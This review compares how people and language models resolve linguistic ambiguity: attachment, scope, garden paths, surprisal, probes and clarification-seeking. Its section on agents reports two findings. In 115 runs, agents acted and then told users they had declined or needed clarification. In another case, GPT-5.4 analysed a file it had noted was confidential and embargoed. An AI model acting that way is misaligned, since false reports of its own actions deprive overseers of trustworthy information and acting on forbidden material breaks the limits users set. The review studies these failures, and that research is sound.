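In "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard", either the son or the man may have the beard. *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 65 English speakers and three models to choose. People chose the nearer noun, "man", 73% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B chose it somewhat more often, 80% to 85% of the time.

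The order of the answers may explain some of this difference. Claude chose the farther noun for 8% of sentences when that answer came first and for 23% when it came second. That 15-point change is larger than the 11-point gap between Claude's average and people's.

Lee and colleagues also changed the nouns to make one reading more plausible. Given "the daughter of the man who had a beard", people rarely chose the daughter as the one with the beard. Given "the son of the woman who had a beard", they usually chose the son.

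| Share choosing the farther noun | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer noun more plausible | 12% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Neither favored | 27% | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Farther noun more plausible | 64% | 73% | 74% | 58% |

Plausibility changed people's choices by 53 points and Llama's by about the same amount. It changed the other two models' choices by more than 70 points. Lee and colleagues describe the models as rigid and people as flexible enough to accept that a woman might have a beard. But some people may have chosen the nearer noun without considering whether it made sense, as good-enough processing would predict.

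*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) found the opposite difference in Turkish, using sentences such as "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Either person could have run away, but a model is more likely than a bodyguard to avoid reporters. Among 86 Turkish speakers, plausibility changed the share choosing the farther noun by 39 percentage points. For three language models, the changes were zero, 10 points in the same direction and 20 points in the opposite direction.

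Karakaş compared the probabilities the models gave to continuations that fitted each reading, rather than asking them a question. Two of the models were small, and Karakaş tested the third, Qwen3 30B, on only 10 sentences of each kind. The 10-point change is the difference between 12 of 20 sentences and 10 of 20, and that sample is too small to rule out an effect as large as people's. The plausibility cues were also subtler than a cue like a woman's beard. The two studies therefore can't show whether their results differ because of the language, the models, the cues or the method.

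In languages other than English, models may also prefer different readings than people do. Earlier studies found that speakers of Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Korean prefer the farther noun in sentences like these. The models Lee and colleagues tested usually preferred the nearer noun, although Llama chose the farther one more than half the time in Russian and Spanish. Such a difference could cause misunderstandings, but Lee and colleagues tested people only in English, and human preferences depend on the sentences used. Karakaş cites research on Turkish in which readers showed no stable preference once the materials were carefully balanced.

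### "Every" and "a"

"A child climbed every tree" usually means that one child climbed them all, but it can also mean that a different child climbed each tree. The first reading follows the order of the words and is called surface scope. The second is called inverse scope.

*Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) compared models with ratings that Fang had previously collected from native speakers and learners of English and Chinese. The participants read a story that fitted one meaning of a sentence and rated the sentence on a seven-point scale. They preferred surface scope in both languages and accepted inverse scope more readily in English than in Chinese.

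Fang and colleagues measured surprisal in seven small models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. Surprisal is lower when a sentence is easier for a model to predict. For sentences like "Every child climbed a tree", surprisal was lower in most models after a story that fitted surface scope, which matches the human preference. For sentences like "A child climbed every tree", every reliable difference favored inverse scope, whereas people's preference for surface scope is especially strong in such English sentences.

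The second kind of sentence is the better test because a reader can accept the first kind in either story without using inverse scope. "Every child climbed a tree" is still true if all the children climbed the same tree.

Surprisal does not reliably show which meaning a model prefers, because it also depends on how the story is worded. One of the published stories contains "Every child climbed a tree" word for word, which makes the test sentence easier to predict whatever it means. Surprisal and seven-point ratings have no common scale, so the size of the gap between models and people is unclear. Fang and colleagues scored the similarity between each model and each group of speakers, and most scores exceeded 0.7, even though many models had the opposite preference from people for "a … every".

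They also asked a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, how probable each sentence was after its story. It favored surface scope for 96.7% of the Chinese sentences and more than 73% of the English ones. Each language had 60 sentences, so at most two of the Chinese ones were exceptions, and DeepSeek-R1 must have favored surface scope for nearly all the Chinese "a … every" sentences. The English "a … every" sentences could still have been evenly split. The reversal may therefore be limited to small models or to measurements based on surprisal.

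### Groups and their parts

People are more likely to refer to two characters as "they" when the characters have similar roles. "They" is more natural after "The waiter and the waitress were in the restaurant" than after a similar sentence about a waiter and a customer. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2025) found the same preference in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. For example, Qwen2.5 gave "they" an average probability of 15% when the roles were similar and 8% when they were not.

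Dang and colleagues also studied sentences in which someone attaches an engine to a boxcar and sends "it" or "them" somewhere. In earlier research, people used "it" more readily after "attached" than after "detached", and tended to take "it" to mean the whole train. Qwen2.5 gave "it" a probability of 36% after "attached" and 51% after "detached", and Dang and colleagues conclude that the model's preference was the opposite of people's.

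This conclusion depends on subtracting the probability of "them" from that of "it". Dividing the probabilities instead leads to the opposite conclusion. "It" was about 73 times as likely as "them" after "attached" and 42 times as likely after "detached", which matches people's preference. The published figures for the other two models are identical to those from a different test, so at least one set is probably wrong.

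The models' answers about ambiguity were also inconsistent. Qwen2.5 and Aya-Expanse classified "it" as ambiguous in all of these sentences and correctly classified it as unambiguous in 97.7% of the clear ones. But when they were asked what "it" referred to, they almost never chose "any of the above". The clear sentences mentioned only one suitable object, as in "The chef prepared the dish and served it", so the models could have answered the ambiguity question correctly just by counting objects.

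Dang and colleagues did not ask people these questions. People might also choose one meaning when asked for a referent, as Zhang and Ding's students usually did with pictures.

### How plausible each word sense is

Readers may find one sense of a word more plausible without ruling out the other. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) contains 19,049 ratings of word senses in 1,899 short stories. In one, Alice and Jeremy are running out of fruit, "so they went out for a date". At least five people rated each sense's plausibility from 1 to 5. About half of the ratings were 1 or 5, and only 15% were 3, so individual readers usually favored one sense.

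The best model, DeepSeek-V3, had a correlation of 0.77 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.83 for people. It gave an acceptable rating 82% of the time, compared with 89% for people. A rating was acceptable if it was within one standard deviation of the human average, or within one point if the standard deviation was less than one point. The human scores come from the person in each group who agreed best with the others, so a typical person would score lower and might do no better than the model.

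Some of the models' errors came from misleading keywords. In one story, a man who has spent years perfecting his craft is waiting for his "cue" in front of an audience, and the last sentence says he is ready to play snooker. People rated the snooker-stick sense 2.8 on average, while GPT-4o rated it 4 and DeepSeek-V3 rated it 5.

Most models also had more trouble with stories that had no ending to suggest which sense was meant. GPT-4o gave acceptable ratings for 71% of these and 78% of those with endings. The reasoning model o3 did about equally well on both, at 77% and 76%.

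Better prompts and training can narrow the gap. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), a paper from a competition that used the same collection, reports that GPT-4o reached 79% when it evaluated each part of the story separately, compared with the 76% Gehring and Roth had measured with their own instructions. Gehring and Roth also trained a small Llama model on the human ratings, which raised its correlation with people's ratings from 0.49 to 0.75 on words it had not seen in training.

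A model that predicted the average rating perfectly might still fail to detect when readers disagree. An average of 3 could mean that everyone finds the sense somewhat plausible, or that half the readers are sure of it and half have ruled it out. The second case is the only one in which readers are likely to misunderstand one another without realizing it.

### How systematic the differences are

The table shows how the models compare with people for each kind of ambiguity.

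| Ambiguity | Preferred reading | Willingness to treat it as open |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun with two possible people | GPT-4o is close to people on clear sentences | Models adjust less than people with the same instructions; with other prompts, GPT-4o often flags more and Llama usually flags less |
| Description after two nouns, in English | Match | Models are somewhat less divided than people |
| Description after two nouns, in Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Korean | Mostly differ | People not tested on the same sentences |
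| Description after two nouns, with subtle plausibility cues in Turkish | Models show no reliable shift in the human direction | Not measured |
| "Every … a" | Mostly match | No common scale |
| "A … every" | Small models often differ; DeepSeek-R1 matches in Chinese | No common scale |
| "They" for people with similar roles | Match | Not measured |
| "It" for joined objects | Depends on the calculation | Models say "ambiguous" when asked but rarely choose "any of the above"; people not tested |
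| Word senses in stories | The best models are close | Most models do worse when the story has no ending |

These results do not show that models generally detect either more or less ambiguity than people. There is better evidence that models can favor the same reading as people but differ in how far they accept the alternative. But this evidence comes mostly from a few models released by 2025, and changing the prompt or the order of the answers sometimes affected the results more than whether people or models were answering.

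A larger study suggests that newer models also differ from people in how they interpret sentences. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in four languages on sentences containing "if". "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" usually implies that I won't pay you otherwise, but "If you're hungry, there are biscuits on the table" doesn't imply that the biscuits depend on your hunger. People drew the "only if" conclusion from ordinary conditionals more than 88% of the time. They gave sentences of the second kind the "biscuit" reading, in which the second part doesn't depend on the first, 57% of the time. Models varied widely, and a common pattern was to give the expected answer for ordinary conditionals but rule out the biscuit reading. These sentences test implied meaning more than ambiguity in the strict sense,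 so the study is only indirect evidence.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) tested another kind of implied meaning by asking people and a model to rate someone's ability based on sentences containing "even" or "only". Both gave higher ratings for "only", but the gap between the two words was larger for the model (3.6 points) than for people (2.2).

Training models to follow instructions may make them favor one reading too strongly. Mo and colleagues had models translate each ambiguous Chinese sentence 50 times. Models without this training produced a mixture of readings, while most models with it strongly favored one. The lost variety may therefore come from the training rather than from an inability to represent both meanings.

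A model can also choose each reading as often as people do overall but differ from them on individual sentences. In Lee and colleagues' test, English speakers chose the farther noun 27% of the time. Even if people were divided on every sentence, a model could match that rate by always choosing the farther noun for 27 sentences out of 100 and never for the rest, so its answers would show none of the disagreement.

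Detecting this difference requires many readers for each sentence, and AmbiCoref has only three.

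## Sentences that mislead at first: reading difficulty in people and models

Garden-path sentences force readers to revise their first choice, whereas lasting ambiguities never do. In "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", most readers first think the girl attacked the lamb, until "remained" shows that "the lamb" is its subject. A reader who had committed to the first reading should slow down or misunderstand the sentence, while one who had kept the correct structure in mind should have little trouble with "remained". But slowing down is only indirect evidence of commitment, because a reader who merely favored the wrong structure would also slow down.

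Language models don't slow down at difficult words, so researchers look at how improbable a model finds the word that reveals the mistake.

### From probability to reading time

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(word | context)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and surprisal rises by one bit each time the probability halves.

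Suppose that after "When the girl attacked the lamb", a model gives a 98% chance to the reading in which the girl attacks the lamb, and 2% to the reading in which the lamb starts a new clause. Suppose also that "remained" has a 1% chance of coming next if the lamb starts a new clause, and no chance otherwise. Its overall probability is then

0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.0002

and its surprisal is 12.3 bits. A comma after "attacked" would rule out the wrong reading, which would raise the probability to 0.01 and lower the surprisal to 6.6 bits. The difference of 5.6 bits equals −log₂ 0.02, so in this simple case it depends only on how much weight the model had left on the correct reading.

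If a word is equally likely on both readings, its surprisal is the same no matter how much probability the model gives each reading. Surprisal therefore rises when a word conflicts with the reading the model favors. A lasting ambiguity need not raise surprisal at all, and can even lower it, because a word that fits two readings gains probability from both.

According to surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy extended in 2008, each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time in every kind of sentence. Researchers estimate this amount from ordinary sentences, controlling for the length, frequency and position of each word. They also include the surprisal of the preceding words, because readers often slow down a word or two late. At two milliseconds per bit, a typical estimate, the missing comma in the example should slow a reader by about 11 milliseconds.

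### How far the predictions fall short

People slow down much more than this. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) made the first careful comparison in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*. They used reading times from earlier experiments in which people pressed a key to reveal each word. Three kinds of garden path had slowed readers by an average of 15, 22 and 28 milliseconds.

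Van Schijndel and Linzen calculated surprisal with two neural networks, one trained on Wikipedia and one on soap-opera dialogue. They included the second in case Wikipedia's long sentences had made complicated structures seem too normal. Both networks correctly predicted that people would slow down but underestimated how much.

The networks also got the order of difficulty wrong. People had more trouble with "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset" than with "The employees understood the contract would be changed", but the networks predicted slightly more trouble with the second. Assuming more milliseconds per bit would make the predicted delays longer but not correct their order.

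*Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 2,000 readers and more closely matched sentences. The table shows how much longer people took to read the word after "remained" in an ambiguous sentence than in a clear version of the same sentence. The delay was largest at that word.

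| Sentence | Extra reading time |
|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms |

The first sentence means that someone fed the lamb to the girl. For sentences like this, GPT-2, a model from 2019, predicted a delay of only 7 milliseconds. Even on the easiest of the three kinds of sentence, people were delayed about 10 times as long as predicted, and the three predictions were too similar to rank.

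The gap is even wider over all three words from "remained" onwards. People took more than 300 milliseconds longer to read them in sentences like the first, but GPT-2's surprisal was only about 4 bits higher, which predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds. To predict the full delay at the same rate, surprisal would have to be 150 bits higher, making the words about 10⁴⁵ times less likely than in the clear version.

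A better model would probably not close the gap. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that larger models, which predict text more accurately, predict human reading times less well. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, added a separate measure of how unexpected a word's grammatical role was. This increased the predicted delays, but they were still far too short.

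People did not always correct their mistake, even after a long delay. When Huang and colleagues asked questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", people answered only 44% correctly for sentences like the first and 37% for sentences like the second.

### Do models keep more readings open?

One possible explanation is that people can keep only a few parses (analyses of a sentence's grammatical structure) in mind, while models can track many. If a model still has the correct parse available when it reaches "remained", the word will be less surprising to it than to a person who has discarded that parse. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) calls this the parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis.

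Researchers can't directly set how many parses an ordinary language model considers, so Timkey and colleagues instead trained 20 recurrent neural network grammars, which build explicit parses as they predict words. After each word, each model keeps only the most probable parses, up to a limit that the researchers varied from 1 to 1,000, and uses them to predict the next word.

Keeping fewer parses made garden-path sentences more surprising, as hypothesized. The effect was largest with 2 to 10 parses. It was smallest with one, because that parse was often so poor that "remained" was surprising even in the clear sentences. But the predicted delays were far shorter than people's at every setting.

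Timkey and colleagues then tested the two extremes. In one condition, they removed every parse that fitted the correct reading, so the model had only the wrong reading when it reached the disambiguating word. In the other, they always kept at least one correct parse available. Removing the correct parses increased the predicted effect, but it was much too small in both conditions.

The number of parses therefore cannot explain the shortfall for models of this type. The models gave the disambiguating word too high a probability even when it was ungrammatical on every parse they had left. The earlier example assumed that this probability was zero. If it is 0.1% instead, the surprisal of "remained" is 9.7 bits when the model gives the correct reading a 2% chance and 10.0 bits when it gives that reading a 0% chance. These values are so close that low surprisal alone can't show that the model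 has kept the correct reading open.

The experiment does not settle how many structures people consider. A reader might keep only one and spend most of the extra time repairing it, which surprisal doesn't measure. Timkey and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that supports this explanation. In that study, surprisal predicted the delay fairly well when readers did not look back at earlier words, but it greatly underestimated how often they looked back.

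### A model trained on human reading times

All these failures involve models trained to predict text, whose predictions may differ from people's expectations. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) asked whether any neural language model could produce the right surprisal. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the garden-path reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected, until the models' surprisal predicted the delays.

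The adjusted models also predicted the delays in garden-path sentences left out of training. These sentences had different ambiguous verbs and disambiguating words from the training sentences, so the models had not just memorized which words people read slowly. Training on one kind of garden path improved predictions for the others, and predictions for ordinary text improved as well.

This disproves the claim that no neural language model's surprisal could match the human delays, but it doesn't show that people slow down because they find the words improbable. If they slow down to repair the structure they had assigned to the sentence, training on reading times could still teach a model to give low probabilities to words that usually require repair. Yoshida and colleagues themselves ask what evidence could then prove surprisal theory wrong. But the method failed on difficulties that probably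 come from memory limits, so it can't fit everything.

### Do people and models misunderstand the same sentences?

Comprehension questions allow a more direct comparison, because people and models can answer the same ones. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". They varied three things:

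- **Order:** "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" has the same meaning but no garden path.
- **Plausibility:** In some sentences, "the child" replaced "the deer", because men seldom hunt children.
- **Verb:** Some verbs make sense without an object. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" means that the boy washed himself.

Each person read one sentence, a word at a time, and had five seconds to answer one question. The researchers counted "no" as the correct answer. The table shows the share of people who answered "no" and the average probability that three of the models gave to that answer.

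| Sentence | People | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunted the deer, garden path | 13% | 15% | 17% | 68% |
| Hunted the deer, reordered | 20% | 22% | 12% | 44% |
| Hunted the child, garden path | 48% | 36% | 79% | 89% |
| Hunted the child, reordered | 56% | 55% | 83% | 92% |
| Washed the dog, garden path | 30% | 20% | 38% | 92% |
| Washed the dog, reordered | 64% | 46% | 71% | 99% |

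The low scores for the deer example are weak evidence about garden paths, because only 20% of people answered "no" even when the sentence had no misleading structure. As Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge, the accurate answer is "not necessarily", so many of these "errors" are probably reasonable guesses.

The washing sentence is a better test because it clearly means that the boy washed himself. The garden path lowered people's score by 33 points and GPT-4o's by almost as much, but the reasoning model o1-preview lost only about 7 points. o1-preview also did much better on the garden path about the deer than on the reordered version, while people did better on the reordered version. Since the reordered sentence should be at least as easy to understand, the score on the deer sentences probably depends partly on how readily a model guesses what the man was hunting.

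Larger models' difficulty rankings of individual sentences were closer to people's. But Gemma 2 9B's surprisal at the disambiguating word had almost no relation to which sentences people misunderstood (a rank correlation of 0.01).

Amouyal and colleagues also had models split each sentence into two simple ones, much as other researchers had people paraphrase such sentences. Almost all the models correctly split more than 90% of the reordered sentences, but all did worse with garden paths. Models therefore misread garden paths, though less often than their answers to the questions about hunting suggest.

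A second study by the same researchers, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), tested 31 models, including newer ones, on four kinds of garden path and three other difficult structures. People scored an average of 26% on the garden paths and 32% on the other structures, while GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, scored 47% and 94%. GPT-5 had little difficulty with sentences such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", but it had trouble with garden paths, as people did. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation.

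With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored between 81% and 94% on each kind of garden-path sentence. Reasoning helped o3 less, and it made the smallest Qwen3 model worse. Some of GPT-5's gain may come from answering more literally. The researchers counted "no" as correct when they asked whether a policeman who "saw the lights were off" had seen the lights, but a sensible reader could say "yes". People had only five seconds to answer and could not reread the sentence, so they might have done better under the models' conditions.

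### What remains of the rejected reading

Both models and people can interpret a garden-path sentence correctly and still keep traces of the first reading. In a 2006 experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, participants read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% after reading a version with a comma that prevented the misreading.

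Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found a similar effect in open-weight models. After the sentence about the deer, the models were more likely to treat "the baby" as the object in "While the nurse washed the baby". The effect was about three-quarters as large as after a sentence in which the man actually hunted the deer. Ding had to control for punctuation, because the models also copied the missing comma, which hid the effect in a simple comparison.

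The trace persists because these models compute a set of numbers for each word from that word and the ones before it, and do not revise the numbers when later words arrive. The numbers for "the deer" therefore still reflect the hunting reading after "ran" has ruled it out. When Ding replaced them with numbers from the version with a comma, the effect almost disappeared in the two largest models tested this way. Replacing the numbers for "ran into the woods" left most of the effect in place. Those later numbers carried information about the correct structure, so the model had kept traces of both readings at different words.

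A statement can also keep influencing a model after it has been explicitly corrected. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the first statement still made "Thursday" a more likely answer. Telling a model that it has misread an instruction may therefore not completely remove the influence of the misreading.

Many models answered that the man had hunted the deer, but they were no more likely to give this answer for sentences that left a stronger trace. Ding also describes work by Hanna and Mueller (2025), who found signs of both readings inside small models, but the parts of the network that answered comprehension questions made little use of those signs.

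Low surprisal is weak evidence that a model has noticed an ambiguity. The model may have kept the second reading open, or it may simply have given a fairly high probability to a word that doesn't fit the first reading. Even a model that represents both readings may be unable to report them, or may report them only when asked.

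## Why models that recognise ambiguity often answer anyway

The gap between what a model represents and what it reports could also explain why it answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. Its activations may contain information about the ambiguity that doesn't affect its judgment, or the model may call a question ambiguous in one conversation and answer it without comment in another.

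### What activations reveal

Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. A typical probe calculates

p(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the list of activations for one word at one layer, *w* and *b* are numbers fitted to labeled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. If the probe correctly labels sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain something that goes along with the label.

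In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) asked four models with about seven billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous. On structural ambiguities, the models were right between 36% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then trained probes to detect ambiguity in 142 variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope". Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps the sentence ambiguous, while "book" leaves only one sensible reading. Probes on the final noun were at least 90% accurate from the fifth layer onwards. Probes at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, reached 85% to 90% from the twelfth layer.

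However, the correct label depends almost entirely on the last noun, so a probe could do just as well by detecting only whether that noun is something to look through. Probes on the first noun and the verb were 60% to 70% accurate, even though these models compute a word's activations without using later words. A probe can reach roughly that accuracy from the balance of labels and differences early in the sentence. The higher accuracy at the end shows that the activations reflect the last noun, and they would do so whether or not the model represents ambiguity. A better test would train a probe on these sentences and apply it to a different kind of ambiguity, such as "small men and women".

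A probe that detects ambiguity in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. The two methods often give different results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction in the activations that best detects truthfulness or sentiment is not the one that best alters it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven attempts to steer a model into answering correctly more often, none of which worked consistently.

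In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on unclear questions. They treated the activations for each word of a question as a point in space and summarized the shape of the resulting cloud in seven numbers. A classifier using only these numbers separated ambiguous from clear questions with an average macro-F1 of 78.6 across eight models, compared with 75.5 for the best alternative. They also steered models towards the activations of similar questions that had led to a request for clarification or a refusal, and away from those of questions the model had answered. This raised the share of clarification requests and refusals from 27% to 51%.

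The steering experiment shows that changing activations can make a model stop and ask, but not that a representation of ambiguity normally controls this behavior. The researchers chose the examples by how the model had responded, so they may have found a general tendency towards caution instead.

Models may also settle on one sense partway through processing a sentence. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small GPT-2 models on recipes or children's stories in which invented words replaced pairs of real ones. The ambiguous word "structalade" could mean "structure" or "marmalade", while the more general "papango" covered both "mango" and "papaya". When a sentence mentioned marmalade as well as structalade, the activations in the middle layers moved closer to those for a sentence about marmalade. Mentioning a mango had no such effect on "papango",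 so the models seem to have chosen one sense for the ambiguous word but not for the general one.

The shift may be partly an artifact, because the two sentences that became more similar both contained "marmalade". Regneri and colleagues acknowledge that activations for mangoes and papayas may also have already been too similar for a shift to show. Their models had only six layers, so the result is weak evidence about where a modern assistant would resolve an ambiguity.

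### Judging a question and answering it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie asked ten models to judge whether questions were ambiguous and, in a separate test, to answer them, then compared the results. The 1,000 questions came from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries, and 575 of them were ambiguous. Many of the ambiguous ones are underspecified, such as "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain. Another model, GPT-5-nano, checked the answers for clarifying questions.

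Eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When answering, none asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time. The table shows six of the models, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | d′ | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
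| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 0.6 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 0.2 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 0.0 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Some of these models could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen2.5 14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and missed most of the ambiguous questions, yet it distinguished the two kinds about as well as GPT-4o did. The two models differed mainly in their criterion, the threshold for calling a question ambiguous, which was 1.3 for GPT-4 and −0.6 for GPT-4o.

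The rare clarifying questions were also poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 14B asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more selective, but its rates mean it asked for clarification on about 13 ambiguous questions and one clear one.

The labels from GPT-5-nano are somewhat unreliable. It labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, and almost none as containing a refusal or a request for clarification. It should have labelled nearly all of them as containing only an answer, but it gave that label to just 91.7%. Even if every inconsistently labelled response contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked one in less than 10% of its responses.

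A more important limitation is that counting clarifying questions misses responses that acknowledge ambiguity without asking anything. "In the US, it started in March" states an assumption, but Su and Cardie would count it as a plain answer. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, counted such responses separately. They told models about a helicopter, an owl and a drum, for example, and then asked "Why can it fly?" Across 227 conversations of this kind in five languages, GPT-4o asked what "it" meant only 5% of the time and hedged another 35%, with wording such as "if you meant the owl".

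Still, models seem to answer questions that they would label as ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's run with a "refuse if ambiguous" setting, GPT-4.1 answered 52% of the ambiguous questions correctly, almost the same as before. If it had refused the 76% that it labelled as ambiguous when asked to judge them, it could have answered at most 24% correctly.

### What retrieved passages change

Many assistants search for relevant documents before they answer. When Su and Cardie gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones.

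The passages also made most models less likely to call a question ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%, and 36% of the clear ones, down from 62%. It became slightly better at telling the two apart (d′ rose to about 0.7), but the main effect was a higher threshold for reporting ambiguity (its criterion moved from −0.6 to about zero). GPT-3.5 Turbo instead called both kinds of question ambiguous more often.

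Clarifying questions became even rarer. The share of ambiguous questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. A passage about the American broadcast can make a question about MasterChef look settled, even though the passage contains no information about where the user lives.

The reasons given for calling a question ambiguous also differed between models and people. Identity was a more common reason for models, as when several people are called Ben Stone, while scope was more common for people, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A model that mainly detects shared names could miss questions in which every name is clear but the level of detail is not. The comparison covers only the questions each model correctly called ambiguous (about 86 for GPT-4), so some of the difference may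 come from which questions those were.

These models are old for a study published in May 2026. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1, from 2025. The main text lists the Claude models as version 3.5, but one appendix table lists them as 4.5, so it is unclear which versions produced which results.

### When the model can act

Misunderstandings can be more serious for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. If someone asks an agent to "finalize" an email, it could save the draft or send it, and only the first is easy to undo.

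*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. (This is not the Liu group that created AmbiEnt.) One task in each pair was clear and possible. The other was the same except for one change that gave the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as an ambiguous action, a missing detail or a broken tool. An agent passed only if it completed the first task and held back on the second, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

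On ambiguous actions, the share of pairs passed ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 53% for GLM-5. When a model completed the clear version correctly, it held back on the ambiguous version an average of only 48% of the time across the 17 models. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.5 held back on 37% of these ambiguous tasks, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4, although each model was tested on fewer than 40 pairs of this kind.

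It is hard to tell whether the agents missed the ambiguities or noticed them and acted anyway. For problems that emerged during a task, such as conflicting evidence or a failing tool, the researchers could check whether a warning sign had appeared in a tool's output. It had in 74% of failures, and the agent continued. Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these were mostly failures of compliance, not awareness, but a warning can appear in an agent's input without affecting its reasoning. In one of the clearer cases, GPT-5.4 wrote that a file was confidential and embargoed, then produced the analysis anyway.

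The agents were no more careful when a mistake would have consequences. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that required only a report. In 115 runs, an agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined or needed clarification.

### Unclear requests in ordinary use

Chatbots also tend to answer when a request is contradictory or meaningless. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2026) sent four models 400 prompts that were underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical, with and without an instruction about seeking clarification. Depending on the model, 58.0% to 98.8% of responses gave substantive content when the model should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred. The instruction reduced this rate only for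 GPT-4.1-mini.

In the original analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 also repeatedly refused ambiguous prompts. Gupta later reran the experiment with each prompt in a separate session and found that the refusals were an artifact of sending prompts one after another in the same conversation. The revised analysis confirmed that models often answered inadequate prompts. But none of the 400 prompts was adequate, so the study could not measure how often models mistake adequate prompts for inadequate ones.

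Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026 in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave them access only to summaries of the conversations. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42.0% of those, or about 21% of all conversations, the user had left something out and Claude had then misread the request.

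The figure of one conversation in five is best taken as a sign that misread, incomplete requests are common, not as the share of conversations in which Claude should have asked a question. The study didn't measure how often Claude asked, and it counted repeated requests for clarification as friction too. A model assigned all the labels. The researchers refined its instructions for each measure until its labels matched their own on ten sample conversations, up from 56% agreement, but they don't report checking its accuracy on new conversations.

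### Does training reward an immediate answer?

Su and Cardie blame the way companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of response they rate highly. If raters prefer complete answers, a model will learn to give them even when it could have identified the ambiguity.

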